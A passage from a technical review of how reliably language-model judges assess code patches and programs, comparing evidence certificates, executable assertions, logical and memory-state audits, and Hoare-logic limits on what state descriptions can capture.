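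| Model | Bad patches missed, of 64 | Good patches rejected, of 64 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 → 36 → 29 | 4 → 4 → 9 | 0.45 → 0.43 → 0.44 |
| GLM-5 | 54 → 53 → 36 | 4 → 7 → 12 | 0.15 → 0.09 → 0.28 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58 → 58 → 40 | 0 → 4 → 11 | 0.22 → 0.06 → 0.24 |

With the gate, all three models caught more bad patches and rejected more good ones. Compared with the ordinary prompt, MCC rose clearly only for GLM-5, and chance could explain part of that increase because the test had only 128 patches. Opus and MiniMax became stricter but not noticeably better at telling good patches from bad ones. One would expect this from a gate that demands more evidence to accept a patch than to reject it.

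An overseer may still want a stricter judge, especially in training, where He and colleagues also consider false acceptances worse than false rejections. But GLM-5 still missed more than half of the bad patches on SWE-bench-Live. On DeepSWE, it missed about 90 of 100 bad patches with the gate and 94 without it.

Opus did better on DeepSWE, where the gated certificate reduced both types of error. It missed about 53 bad patches instead of 60 and rejected about 5 good ones instead of 9. The prose certificate had already achieved much of this reduction, with 57 bad patches missed and 5 good ones rejected. He et al. do not claim that the gate had an effect on Opus 4.8. They also caution that their DeepSWE template included an extra check they designed with knowledge of this benchmark.

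Intermediate versions of the system were tested with GLM-5 to find out which part helped. The working loop keeps the records and prompts the model about what is missing. Adding it to the unchanged prose certificate raised F1 on SWE-bench-Live from 0.268 to 0.301, which is within the normal variation between runs. Replacing the prose certificate with a gated one raised F1 to 0.383.

The full system, which scores 0.543, also deletes raw search results once the model has recorded what it needs, and adds the extra requirements for accepting a patch. These two changes account for more than half of the total gain, but the ablation doesn't separate their effects. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra reading, since the full system scored the same when limited to the number of turns the ordinary judge had used.

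The loop made the most difference in finding faulty lines. He and colleagues counted how many irrelevant lines a developer would read when checking the judge's top five guesses. Across 100 Java bugs, the average fell from 71.0 with the prose certificate to 19.8 with the loop, and to 17.2 with both the loop and the gated certificate. Part of the reduction comes from a rule that limits each guess to 40 lines.

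### Weighing the two studies

Ugare and Chandra found a clear benefit from a prose certificate, and He and colleagues found almost none, but the two studies used different tasks and models. Ugare and Chandra's judge always had a second patch to compare with, usually a working one, while He and colleagues' judge had to decide from one patch and its tests. With the prose certificate, Opus 4.8 improved on one of He and colleagues' collections and got slightly worse on the other. Because the models differ, these results don't directly contradict those for Opus 4.5.

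Each team was also testing its own method. He and colleagues designed the gated certificate and ran the rival template themselves. They ran the gated version three times but the ordinary prompt and prose certificate only once, so nobody knows how much those scores would vary between runs. For this reason, they present their tables as descriptive rankings. Ugare and Chandra used older bugs whose fixes the models may have seen in training. They reply that any such exposure would affect both prompts equally, which is plausible but untested. The code in He and colleagues' patch tests is newer than the models.

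An outside study, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that organized evidence can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Reviewing models were given a prepared summary of a patch, the requirements it covered and work that might be missing. No program had checked the summary. On 32 patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the bad ones from the patch alone and rejected almost no good ones. With the summary, it caught 91% of the bad patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. The models received the summary instead of writing it, so the study is only indirect evidence about certificates.

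### What a cited line does not prove

For patches, He and colleagues' gate requires the "cited" grade, which only establishes that the file and line exist. This check still catches some mistakes. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) examined 1,080 answers from six models that were supposed to cite file names and line numbers. Of the failures, 48% had no citation, 28% had one in the wrong format, 16% cited locations that did not exist, and 8% cited lines that the model had not been shown.

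A judge can cite a real line of code and still draw a false conclusion from it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a Django setting should accept only the values `True` and `False`. An agent added a test and a check that rejects any value `not in (True, False)`. A judge could cite this check and conclude that the setting now accepts only those two values. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through and the official test still fails.

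Mistakes of this kind seem to be much more common than invented references. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the reasoning of four models as they fixed bugs. They estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false. Among claims about how the existing code behaved, an AI checker judged 13.5% false. In a sample of the false claims that the researchers examined by hand, only 11.3% named a wrong or nonexistent object. More than half named the right object but misstated what it did, and another quarter were too general.

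In one case, an agent added a function named `validate` to the settings for a cache and claimed that the program would call it when loading them. The loader calls functions with that name only for top-level settings, and these were nested inside another group, so the patch accepted invalid settings. A certificate could cite both the new function and the loader, and every reference would pass the check.

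These claims came from models writing patches, so judges filling in certificates may make false claims at a different rate. False claims also don't always lead to wrong results. Of the attempts that passed their tests, 96.7% contained at least one false claim, often about code that the patch didn't depend on. A judge may therefore reach the right verdict despite an error in its certificate, but readers can't tell from the citations which claims to trust.

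Logical checks can test a claim as well as its reference. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla and Balakrishnan (2026) report that such checks caught six of an agent's eight wrong judgments on 20 questions about program equivalence.

### Evidence from running the code

He and colleagues reserve their highest grade, "witnessed", for events that the system itself has observed. They tested the grade on warnings from two programs that search Java code for likely bugs. For each warning, the model had to write a small program that triggers the suspected fault. The system ran this program and awarded the grade only if the fault occurred at the exact line given in the warning.

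With GLM-5, the certificate system confirmed 293 of 475 warnings that the code might use a missing object. An ordinary agent that could also run code, but had no certificate, confirmed 253. Of 117 warnings about files or other resources left open, the certificate system confirmed 62 and the ordinary agent 58. The certificate system cost $3.66 per warning, compared with $8.83 for the ordinary agent, partly because it ran code less often.

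He and colleagues also used 142 pairs of small programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. The system confirmed the fault in every faulty version and in none of the repaired ones, although the model had tried to demonstrate a fault in 138 of the repaired versions. The check is not foolproof, because its crash detector alone would have accepted two fake error reports that the researchers wrote by hand. No model produced such a fake in the experiment.

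Guo and colleagues found a similarly large benefit from execution. On 122 patches, GPT-4.1 with unchecked notes caught 69% of the bad patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When it received the results of the official tests instead, it judged all 122 correctly, though an overseer who has those results hardly needs a judge.

Running code also provides much stronger evidence for a bug than for its absence. A program that triggers the fault proves that the fault can occur, although it doesn't show that real users of the code would encounter it. If the model finds no such program, the system reports only that it found none within its budget, and the warning may still be correct.

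## Checking whether the descriptions are true

Checking every step of a proof takes a lot of work. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a short Rust program for which a solver produced a 10,003-line proof. More than four-fifths of it is low-level steps, such as showing that a value equals itself. A judge that writes descriptions in English does none of this checking, so nothing stops it from passing on a false description.

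### How errors could add up

Suppose a judge writes 30 descriptions for a program and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

Almost half of all programs would then have at least one faulty description. To reduce that to one in ten, the judge would have to get each description right about 99.65% of the time.

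A description counts as "right" here if it follows from the previous description and the code. Otherwise one mistake could count many times. For example, a judge might write that x is 2 when it is really 3. If the next line adds 1 to x and the judge then writes that x is 3, that description is false, because x is now 4, but it counts as right because it follows from the previous one.

Errors in the descriptions are probably not independent, because they will tend to cluster in programs that are harder to describe. The average error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many programs are affected. With 100 programs and 30 descriptions each, a 2% error rate means 60 errors. If each error falls in a different program, only 40 programs are free of errors, but if they all fall in the same two programs, 98 are.

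Some errors are also harmless. A false statement about a variable doesn't matter if the program overwrites the variable before using it, or if the requirement doesn't depend on that variable. If only one error in five could change the verdict, the calculation becomes 0.996³⁰, and about 89% of programs would have no harmful error.

### How often models state values correctly

Researchers have measured how well models predict what a program does, though mostly for single runs. An early benchmark, CRUXEval (2024), uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines to test whether models can predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. REval (2025) added questions about what happens during the run, such as the value of a variable after a particular line.

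*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to longer programs and runs. Its 400 cases came from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to contest problems. For each case, a model had to predict the final output for two inputs, one with a short run and one with a longer run. For the longer run, it also had to state the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop. The models could not execute code. The table gives the share of correct answers with reasoning switched on.

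| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

With reasoning switched off or at its minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct values inside the loop in 7.8% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B in none. An answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. In one case, a loop runs 1,002 times over a string of zeros and ones, and the model has to give the exact values of three variables after 501 passes. One of those values is 63,250.

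A model that worked through all 1,002 passes and got each one right 99.9% of the time would finish correctly in only 37% of attempts. But a model may not work through every pass, because it can recognize a familiar algorithm or find a formula that skips the repetition. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the model and the type of question, they found no clear evidence that longer runs or larger states led to more errors. This is another reason to doubt that errors build up at a fixed rate per step.

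Questions about real repositories are harder. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi et al., 2026) tested five models on 480 questions about test runs in 12 large Python projects, with correct answers taken from recordings of the runs. The best model answered 37.71% correctly, and only 6% on questions about which assignment supplied a value used later. The researchers read all 299 of its wrong answers and found that 93% were real misunderstandings rather than formatting slips or small numerical errors. The model often described code that never ran, left out less prominent paths, or looked at a few tests and assumed that the rest behaved the same way.

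A model can also predict the right output and be wrong about the states that lead to it. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng et al., 2026) tested this on 60 problems, each with several correct programs. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 predicted about 97% of final outputs correctly but answered only 65% of the questions about intermediate states correctly. It answered all of these questions correctly for only 26% of problems. However, *CoRE* asked the models that wrote the questions to pick the most error-prone step in each run. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous, since seven of the eight models tested scored between 63% and 68% on the intermediate questions, even though their output scores differed more.

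None of these percentages can replace the 98% in the calculation above, because the tests require exact values from one run, whereas a state description covers many runs in general terms. A judge that writes "s is the sum of the numbers up to x" has to find a statement that holds for every input, but it doesn't have to do the addition. Still, the results show that an overseer shouldn't assume a model's account of a program's state is accurate.

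Training on recorded runs can improve a model's predictions. Meta trained its Code World Model this way, and Chen and colleagues cite results for an 8-billion-parameter version. Adding the recordings raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, its score for fixing real bugs was 18.4% with the recordings and 18.6% without them. Better state prediction does not automatically carry over to other work with code, and it may not carry over to judging either.

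### Descriptions that a computer can run

One way to check a description is to write it as an *executable assertion*, a true-or-false expression that runs inside the program. For the earlier program that keeps only the last digit of 2ⁿ, the mistaken description "x is 2 raised to the number of passes" becomes the last line here:

```
x = 1
for i in range(n):
    x = 2 * x % 10
    assert x == 2 ** (i + 1)
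```

The assertion holds on every pass with n = 3 but fails on the last pass with n = 4. The check therefore needs an input that reaches the error, but not the program's expected output for that input. Unlike a solver that checks a loop invariant, it proves nothing about untested inputs.

Le-Anh and colleagues train models to write such assertions using a method called SpecCoder. In their example, a program that merges overlapping intervals sorts them by end point when it should sort them by starting point. The useful assertion is that each interval starts no earlier than the one before it. For the intervals [10, 20] and [1, 100], the faulty sort leaves [10, 20] first, so the assertion fails at once. Without it, the program would return [10, 100], losing the numbers from 1 to 9.

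This assertion states what should be true of the code, whereas HoarePrompt's descriptions are meant to state what is actually true of it. If an assertion expresses a judge's description of the code as written, its failure proves the description false, but if it expresses the intended behavior, either the program or the assertion may be wrong.

An assertion can also be true and useless. The number of intervals is never negative, for instance, whether or not the program has a bug. Le-Anh and colleagues therefore score assertions in two ways, using a correct program and versions of it with deliberate one-line bugs:

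$$\text{correctness}=\frac{\text{tests on which the assertion is always true in the correct program}}{\text{tests that reach it in the correct program}}$$

$$\text{rejection}=\frac{\text{altered programs in which the assertion fails}}{\text{altered programs that reach it after the changed line}}$$

They call the second score completeness. They also measure whether assertions run at all, since models sometimes refer to variables that don't exist at that point.

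The researchers build training examples from human-written solutions that pass more than 30 tests. A language model inserts plausible one-line bugs, such as a wrong condition or a missing update. The researchers keep an altered program only if it passes at least one test and fails at least one. A teacher model then adds assertions to the correct solution and revises them after checking them on the correct and altered programs. An annotated solution enters the training data only if its assertions are always true in the correct program and each one that could catch altered programs rejects at least 90% of them.

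The student model learns to produce the finished annotations, without the intermediate attempts. Some of its examples pair a buggy program with assertions that describe the intended behavior. These examples teach it to annotate a program according to the requirement, even when the code does something else.

The next table compares Qwen2.5-Coder models before and after this training, on 150 Codeforces problems that the researchers kept out of the training data.

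| Model size | Share of assertions that run | Correctness | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| 32B | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

Before training, even the largest model mostly wrote assertions that could not be used to tell correct programs from altered ones. Training improved this greatly, but the correctness scores are still a problem for a judge. The average score is 0.81, which means that an average assertion fails on about a fifth of the tests that reach it even though the program is correct. The researchers knew which programs were correct, but an overseer checking a new program doesn't, so they can't tell whether a failure comes from a bug or a bad assertion.

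Le-Anh and colleagues then gave a judge the assertions, including any that had failed, and asked whether programs for these problems were correct. The wrong programs were real submissions by contestants. Each cell lists the results for a bare prompt, a step-by-step prompt, HoarePrompt and SpecCoder, in that order.

| Model size | MCC | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.236 → 0.211 → 0.310 → 0.307 | 26.7% → 22.7% → 28.7% → 18.0% |
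| 14B | 0.283 → 0.229 → 0.366 → 0.384 | 10.0% → 16.0% → 11.3% → 11.3% |
| 32B | 0.394 → 0.248 → 0.455 → 0.493 | 10.7% → 12.7% → 16.0% → 5.3% |

SpecCoder and HoarePrompt had similar MCCs, and the differences could be due to chance. But SpecCoder missed clearly fewer bugs than HoarePrompt with the smallest and largest models, and it used about a fiftieth as many tokens with every model. It's unclear how many correct programs each method rejected, because the printed rates for correct programs add up to 50% instead of 100%.

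The comparison also mixes several changes, because SpecCoder had specially trained models and access to the results of running the program, while HoarePrompt had neither. A fairer test would give HoarePrompt's judge the same results, or withhold the failed assertions from SpecCoder's judge.

Running assertions also requires the set-up work that judges avoid by only reading code. An assertion can only use values available when it runs. For example, checking that `x` equals its original value plus `n` requires an auxiliary variable that saved the original value before the program changed `x`.

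### Claims as logical facts

If a program can't be run, another option is to translate a judge's claims into logic and check whether its conclusion follows. Sistla and Balakrishnan do this with Datalog, a language in which a program consists of facts and of rules for deriving new facts. They separate two conditions that a sound explanation has to meet:

$$\text{what the code does}\Rightarrow\text{the judge's claims}$$

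$$\text{the judge's claims}\Rightarrow\text{the property to be shown}$$

Their system checks only the second. A small example shows the consequence. Suppose that the function `output` should only ever receive zeros:

```
int a = 0;
int d = 2;
output(d);
int c = a;
output(c);
```

A language model writes down facts, such as that `a` is zero, that `d` is not zero, and that `c` is a copy of `a`. The rules then derive that `c` is zero and that the program violates the requirement when it passes `d` to `output`. But if the model had wrongly recorded `d` as zero, the rules would have derived no violation. The evidence gate of He and colleagues has the same weakness.

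Sistla and Balakrishnan tested the method on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 8 of them wrongly, and the logical check caught 6 of these errors. It also contradicted 3 correct answers. Taking the result of the check as the final verdict gives these counts:

| | Judge alone | With the logical check |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs judged equivalent, of 12 | 6 | 0 |
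| Equivalent pairs judged different, of 8 | 2 | 5 |
| MCC (calculated from these counts) | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The check removed every false acceptance but more than doubled the false rejections. It is strict by design and treats two functions with different names as different. In one case, a condition changed from `has_value` to `IsEmpty`, and the judge treated the functions as exact opposites because of their names. They weren't, and the check caught the mistake. In another, someone replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` statements. The judge correctly called the two versions equivalent, but there was no way to express the reason using the available facts, so the check marked them as different.

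Twenty questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers chose 15 of them because their rules could handle the code. The method also needs a vocabulary of facts for each kind of question and a formal statement of what the judge has to show. That statement is simple for equivalence, but somebody would first have to write it for a requirement that runs to several paragraphs of English.

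The translation can also lose information. In a second experiment, an agent explained the causes of 20 memory bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The check confirmed only 18 of these, because the model's translations often left out facts that were in the explanations. Combining the facts from five translations raised the number to 36. The check confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, so its confirmations were trustworthy in this test, but most of the explanations it didn't confirm were also valid.

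Sistla and Balakrishnan suggest closing the gap in the first condition with tools that extract facts from the code automatically. Such tools can establish where a value comes from or which condition controls whether a line runs. They would not establish that an English description like "`x` is a first name" is true.

### Auditing each state change against the source

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's claims with the code itself. Its system, VERA, covers a narrow class of security flaws, namely mistakes in using memory and similar resources in C and C++ programs. These flaws suit an audit because the relevant state is simple. A block of memory is either allocated or freed, and a pointer that refers to no memory is null. Using memory after it has been freed is a flaw, and so is freeing it twice.

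The judge has to fill in a structured record instead of explaining its verdict in prose. It lists the pointers and memory operations, each change of state with the path on which it happens, the flaws it found and its verdict. VERA then compares this record with the source code. In the following excerpt, `e` points to an entry in a cache:

```
cache_remove(cache, key);    /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
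    free(e->name);
    free(e);
}
audit_log("evicted", key, e->name);
```

The function `cache_remove` only takes the entry out of an index, but the comment is misleading, and the judge assumed that the function frees `e`. The table compares the actual state of `e` with the judge's record when the count in the second line reaches zero:

| Operation | Actual state of `e` afterwards | Judge's record |
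|---|---|---|
| `cache_remove` | Allocated | Freed |
| `--e->refs` | Allocated | Use after free |
| `free(e)` | Freed | Missing |
| `audit_log` | Use after free | Missing |

The judge's verdict, that the code is vulnerable, is correct. But a developer who relied on its explanation would repair the wrong line.

VERA audits each record in eight stages. Six mainly use ordinary code to check, for example, whether the record lists every operation in the source and whether each state change has an operation that could cause it. In this case, they would find that nothing in the visible code lets `cache_remove` free `e`. The other two stages use a language model to look for unsupported assumptions and for pointers that refer to the same memory.

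To test the audit, Hu and colleagues inserted known errors into records. Ordinary code caught every inserted error in the order of state changes and every verdict that contradicted its record. It caught only 53% to 68% of errors in the lists of variables and operations, depending on the type of flaw. The search for unsupported assumptions was less reliable, finding 20% to 47% of them with GPT-4.1.

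The researchers then audited records from six models. Right verdicts had errors about as often as wrong ones:

| Error in the record | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Skipped step | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong state change | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the record | 64% | 59% |

(The paper's abstract also says that about 60% of correct verdicts in a separate review by hand came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results of that review don't support this figure. They show unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model.)

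Because the error rates are similar, an overseer who discarded every verdict with a flawed record would lose right verdicts about as often as wrong ones. The audit therefore improves explanations more than it helps to sort verdicts. One reason may be that many of the right verdicts were lucky, since a judge that does little better than chance has reasoning with little connection to whether it is right. In the manual review, four models judged pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and were right only 46% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

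The audit also suggests that a model's errors on similar programs are related. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which are usually almost identical. In 44% of pairs, the records for both versions had an error in the list of variables or operations. If errors in the two versions were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. Asking the same model about a slightly different program is therefore a weak check on its first answer.

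VERA's rules describe how memory and other resources behave, and each new class of flaw needs its own rules. The audit can't check operations inside functions whose code is unavailable. It also has no rule for checking whether `best_so_far` holds the best product so far, which is the kind of description that a judge of ordinary correctness has to get right. Like the other checks, it can pass a true description that leaves out the fault.

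### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

Even true descriptions are of no use if a judge would reach the same verdict without them. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, propose two ways to check for this problem without knowing the right verdicts. They tested MARCH, an existing system with three agents. The first forms an opinion about a program, the second splits that opinion into separate claims, and the third checks each claim without seeing the first agent's reasoning. They gave MARCH pairs of programs for the same problem, one correct and one with a subtle bug, and it picked the program with more claims that passed the check.

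The researchers measured how often the system asked the same questions about both programs, which happened in 76.6% of comparisons. Answers to identical questions are unlikely to tell the programs apart. The researchers also measured how often the checking agent agreed with the claims it received, which was 80.7% of the time. Agreement is harder to interpret, since a checker should agree with true claims, but a checker that agrees with nearly everything provides little evidence, whatever the reason.

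MARCH divides a judgment into small claims and checks each one. Every stage ran without reporting an error, but MARCH chose the right program in only 20.7% of comparisons, mostly because it declared ties. The same model chose correctly 73.4% of the time when the researchers simply asked it which program was right. The judges were small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

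Aly and colleagues also used the first measure as a filter, which withholds an answer when the questions for both programs are the same. With the filter, MARCH answered about half of the comparisons and was right on 36.9% of those. If 76.6% of comparisons had identical questions, the filter should have withheld more than half of the answers, so the two figures probably come from different samples or definitions. The filter needs no extra output from the system, because it only compares questions already written. It can't detect questions that differ but still miss the bug.

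The same idea would work for state descriptions. HoarePrompt's dataset already pairs many wrong programs with their corrected versions. If a model writes the same descriptions for both versions, the descriptions can't be why a judge accepts one and rejects the other. Another test would be to swap the descriptions between the two programs. The judge should then make more mistakes if it relies on the descriptions, and its verdicts would stay the same if it ignores them.

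## Errors that the judge's descriptions leave out

A check can expose a false description, but it doesn't help when a description is true of the program and would also be true of one that behaves differently. Suppose a description D fits both a good state, from which the rest of the program reaches the right result, and a bad state, from which it doesn't. A judge that sees only D from then on can't tell which of the two states the program is in.

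### Two grids with one description

The following Python program should make a 3-by-3 grid of zeros, set one cell to 1 and add up all the cells:

```
grid = [[0] * 3] * 3
grid[0][0] = 1
total = sum(sum(row) for row in grid)
```

The total should be 1, but the program gives 3. The expression `[0] * 3` creates a single row, and the outer `* 3` puts that same row into the grid three times, so a change to one row appears in all of them. A correct first line would be `grid = [[0] * 3 for _ in range(3)]`, which creates a new row each time.

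| | Separate rows | One shared row |
|---|---|---|
| Description after the first line | A 3-by-3 grid of zeros | A 3-by-3 grid of zeros |
| Rows after setting one cell | 100, 000, 000 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Total | 1 | 3 |

The description in the first row of the table is true in both cases. The two grids print identically and are equal under Python's `==`, so an executable assertion that compares the grid with three rows of zeros would pass for both.

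Now suppose that a judge receives this description, the requirement and the last two lines of code. Its input is the same for the right program and the wrong one, so it accepts both with the same probability p. For this pair of programs,

$$\Pr(\text{false acceptance})+\Pr(\text{false rejection})=p+(1-p)=1$$

Making the judge stricter or more lenient only exchanges one type of error for the other. A stronger model or a longer chain of reasoning can't reduce the sum of the two either, because the difference between the programs is no longer in the input. Only a more precise description can help, such as "a 3-by-3 grid of zeros in which all three rows are the same list".

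HoarePrompt's final judge receives the code as well as the descriptions, so this argument does not apply to it directly. A model trained on enough Python to predict how lists repeat can reject the program from its first line. The description doesn't contribute to that verdict and may even make it harder to reach. The prompt for each block contains the current description and that block, but not the earlier code. If the program made the grid first and changed the cell inside a later loop, the prompt for the loop would describe the grid only as "a 3-by-3 grid of zeros". The model would probably then give the total as 1, and HoarePrompt would insert this false statement into the program as a comment. The final judge would have to detect the problem in the code and disregard the comment. The limit applies fully to CoCoA, whose judge receives only an explanation of the code.

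The problem remains even with an ideal description, because Bouras and colleagues define one by comparing M(D) with the exact set of states the code can produce, but don't specify what a state includes. If it includes only the values in the grid, a grid with shared rows and a grid with separate rows count as the same state, and "a 3-by-3 grid of zeros" describes that state perfectly.

### The same limit in logic and program analysis

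Logicians met this problem when they asked whether Hoare's rules are complete, meaning that every true triple has a proof. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) uses an example to show that they are not. After `x := 0`, x is not 1. The assignment rule reduces this claim to "0 is not 1", which Hoare's rules can't prove because they contain no arithmetic. Adding axioms for arithmetic would not make them complete, because Gödel showed that no proof system can prove exactly the true statements of arithmetic.

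Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, therefore proved a more limited result, now known as relative completeness. It allows a proof to use any true statement about the data without proving it. The rules are then complete on one condition, which is that the language of the descriptions is expressive enough. For every precondition P and program S, it must contain a formula Q that describes the resulting states exactly:

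$$M(Q)=\mathrm{sp}(M(P),\,S)$$

Mitchell Wand showed in the same year that a language can fail this condition. He found a true triple that has no proof because no formula in the language describes the states in the middle of the program.

Winskel explains in *Completeness of the Hoare rules* that Cook's approach separates weaknesses in the language from weaknesses in the rules. The distinction is useful for AI judges too. A better model may reason more reliably from one description to the next, but it still can't use a difference that the descriptions omit. English can describe a shared row, so the practical limit is what the judge writes, which depends on its template and habits.

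Sometimes none of the program's variables holds the missing fact. Susan Owicki and David Gries address this in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (1976). Suppose two processes, A and B, run at the same time, and each adds 1 to x in a single uninterruptible step. If x starts at 0, it must end at 2, but a proof that mentions only x can't show this. A may run before or after B, so the proof can establish only that x is 1 or 2 when A finishes. The same is true of B, and the two claims together still allow x = 1.

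The solution is to add two auxiliary variables, a and b, which both start at 0. Process A sets a to 1 in the same step that adds to x, and process B does the same with b. Then x = a + b is always true. When both processes have finished, a and b are both 1, so x is 2. Neither variable affects the program's behavior, so both can be deleted after the proof. HoarePrompt's index for iterators is also an auxiliary variable.

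Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, makes descriptions coarser on purpose. An analyzer replaces the exact set of possible states Σ with a simpler description α(Σ). Write γ for the function that turns a description back into the set of states that fit it. The analyzer is sound if it never loses a real state:

$$\Sigma\subseteq\gamma(\alpha(\Sigma))$$

For example, an analyzer that describes numbers by ranges would replace "x is −1 or 1" with "x is between −1 and 1". The range also contains 0, so if the next line divides by x, the analyzer warns of a division by zero that can't happen.

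This is a false alarm, as are all of a sound analyzer's errors, because the analyzer has to consider every state that fits its description. A language model doesn't have to, and when given "a 3-by-3 grid of zeros", it will probably treat the grid as the usual three separate rows and miss the bug. Telling it to consider every state that fits might catch the bug, but would also produce more false alarms.

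### Which omissions a better template could cure

The shared row is a piece of state that a judge may never think to mention. Python's default arguments create another:

```
def collect(x, seen=[]):
    seen.append(x)
    return seen
```

The call `collect(1)` returns [1], but a later call `collect(2)` returns [1, 2], because Python creates the default list once and reuses it in later calls. The description "Returns a list containing `x`" is true of both calls, so it leaves out the error. A template can prevent such omissions by including questions about which names refer to the same object and what persists between calls. But whoever writes the template has to know about each kind of hidden state in advance, and every extra question makes the descriptions longer. In Bouras and colleagues' pilot tests, describing the full state at every point helped less than describing a few key points.

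A description can also mention the right part of the state in too little detail. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* recounts that Foley and Hoare's 1971 correctness proof of the sorting program Quicksort used two conditions: the final array must be in ascending order, and it must be a rearrangement of the original elements. A program that overwrites every element with 0 satisfies the first condition, so "the array is now sorted" does not distinguish it from a correct program. A template can include a question about how each result relates to the original input, which would expose this fault. But no template can set the right level of detail for every program, because an exact description may be as long as the code.

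#### Properties that no single state shows

Some requirements concern the whole run. A program may produce the right answer too slowly to be useful, yet its final state will look the same as a fast program's. An auxiliary variable that counts steps can add running time to the state, and a template can then require a limit on the count.

Whether a program stops at all is harder to see, because a postcondition only covers runs that end. Take this program from *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic*, which divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

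```
q := 0;  r := x
while y <= r:
    r := r - y
    q := q + 1
```

The invariant "x = y × q + r, and r is at least 0" is true after every pass of the loop. When the loop ends, r is also smaller than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder. But if y is 0 and x is 0 or more, the loop never ends, although the invariant remains true.

To rule this out, a proof needs a shrinking quantity t, like the one Turing asked for. If B is the loop's condition, S its body, I the invariant and z the value of t before the pass, the extra requirements are

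$$I\Rightarrow t\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\{\,I\wedge B\wedge t=z\,\}\;S\;\{\,t<z\,\}$$

Here t can be r, but only if y is positive. If the template required a careful judge to state what shrinks on every pass, the judge would therefore consider the case y = 0.

Whether a program keeps a secret depends on how its runs compare when only the secret differs. Suppose a login page must not reveal which accounts exist, but it displays "wrong password" for an existing account and "login failed" for a missing one. The description "displays an error message" is true of both runs, and neither looks wrong on its own, so the leak shows only when the two are compared. Verifiers can make this comparison by treating two copies of a program as one larger program and describing both states together. A template could have the judge say in plain words whether anything visible would change if only the secret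 changed.

#### Code outside the judge's view

A judge may also have to describe a state that depends on code it hasn't seen. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, for example, some errors came from guesses about outside libraries. Liu, Li and colleagues give an exact account of this problem in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026). One of their examples is a short C function:

```
int f(struct S *s) {
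    int *p = s->a;
    memset(s, 0, sizeof(*s));
    return p[0];
}
```

The question is whether the function always returns 0. The call to `memset` fills the structure `s` with zeros. If the field `a` is an array stored inside the structure, `p` points into the zeroed memory and the function always returns 0. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, that memory keeps its old contents and the function may return something else. The fragment doesn't include the structure's definition, so we can't tell which case applies.

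Liu and colleagues call any program that contains the fragment and supplies the missing parts a *completion*. A *completion model* K is the set of completions that one is willing to consider, such as all those that compile, or all those that follow the usual conventions. A claim about the fragment is then a claim about K:

$$\text{“there is a bug”: }\exists C\in K,\ C\text{ has the bug}$$

$$\text{“this is correct”: }\forall C\in K,\ C\text{ is correct}$$

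Accepting a fragment is the stronger claim, since it has to hold for every completion. Two judges can also reason well and still disagree if they have different completions in mind. This happened with a function in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The function stores a character and moves a pointer forward without checking for free space. Someone reported this as a buffer overflow, meaning that the program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The developers rejected the report because the function's callers are supposed to check for space first.

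To make such assumptions visible, Liu and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.4 write the missing code and an input that triggers the reported bug. They tried this on 27 false claims, 12 of them rejected bug reports about curl and 15 of them claims about small programs. The number of claims the agent could seemingly confirm depended on what it was free to assume:

| Permitted completions | False claims “confirmed”, of 27 |
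|---|---|
| Anything that compiles | 19 |
| Whatever the model considered plausible | 11 |
| Plausible completions, with extra facts from the researchers | 0 |

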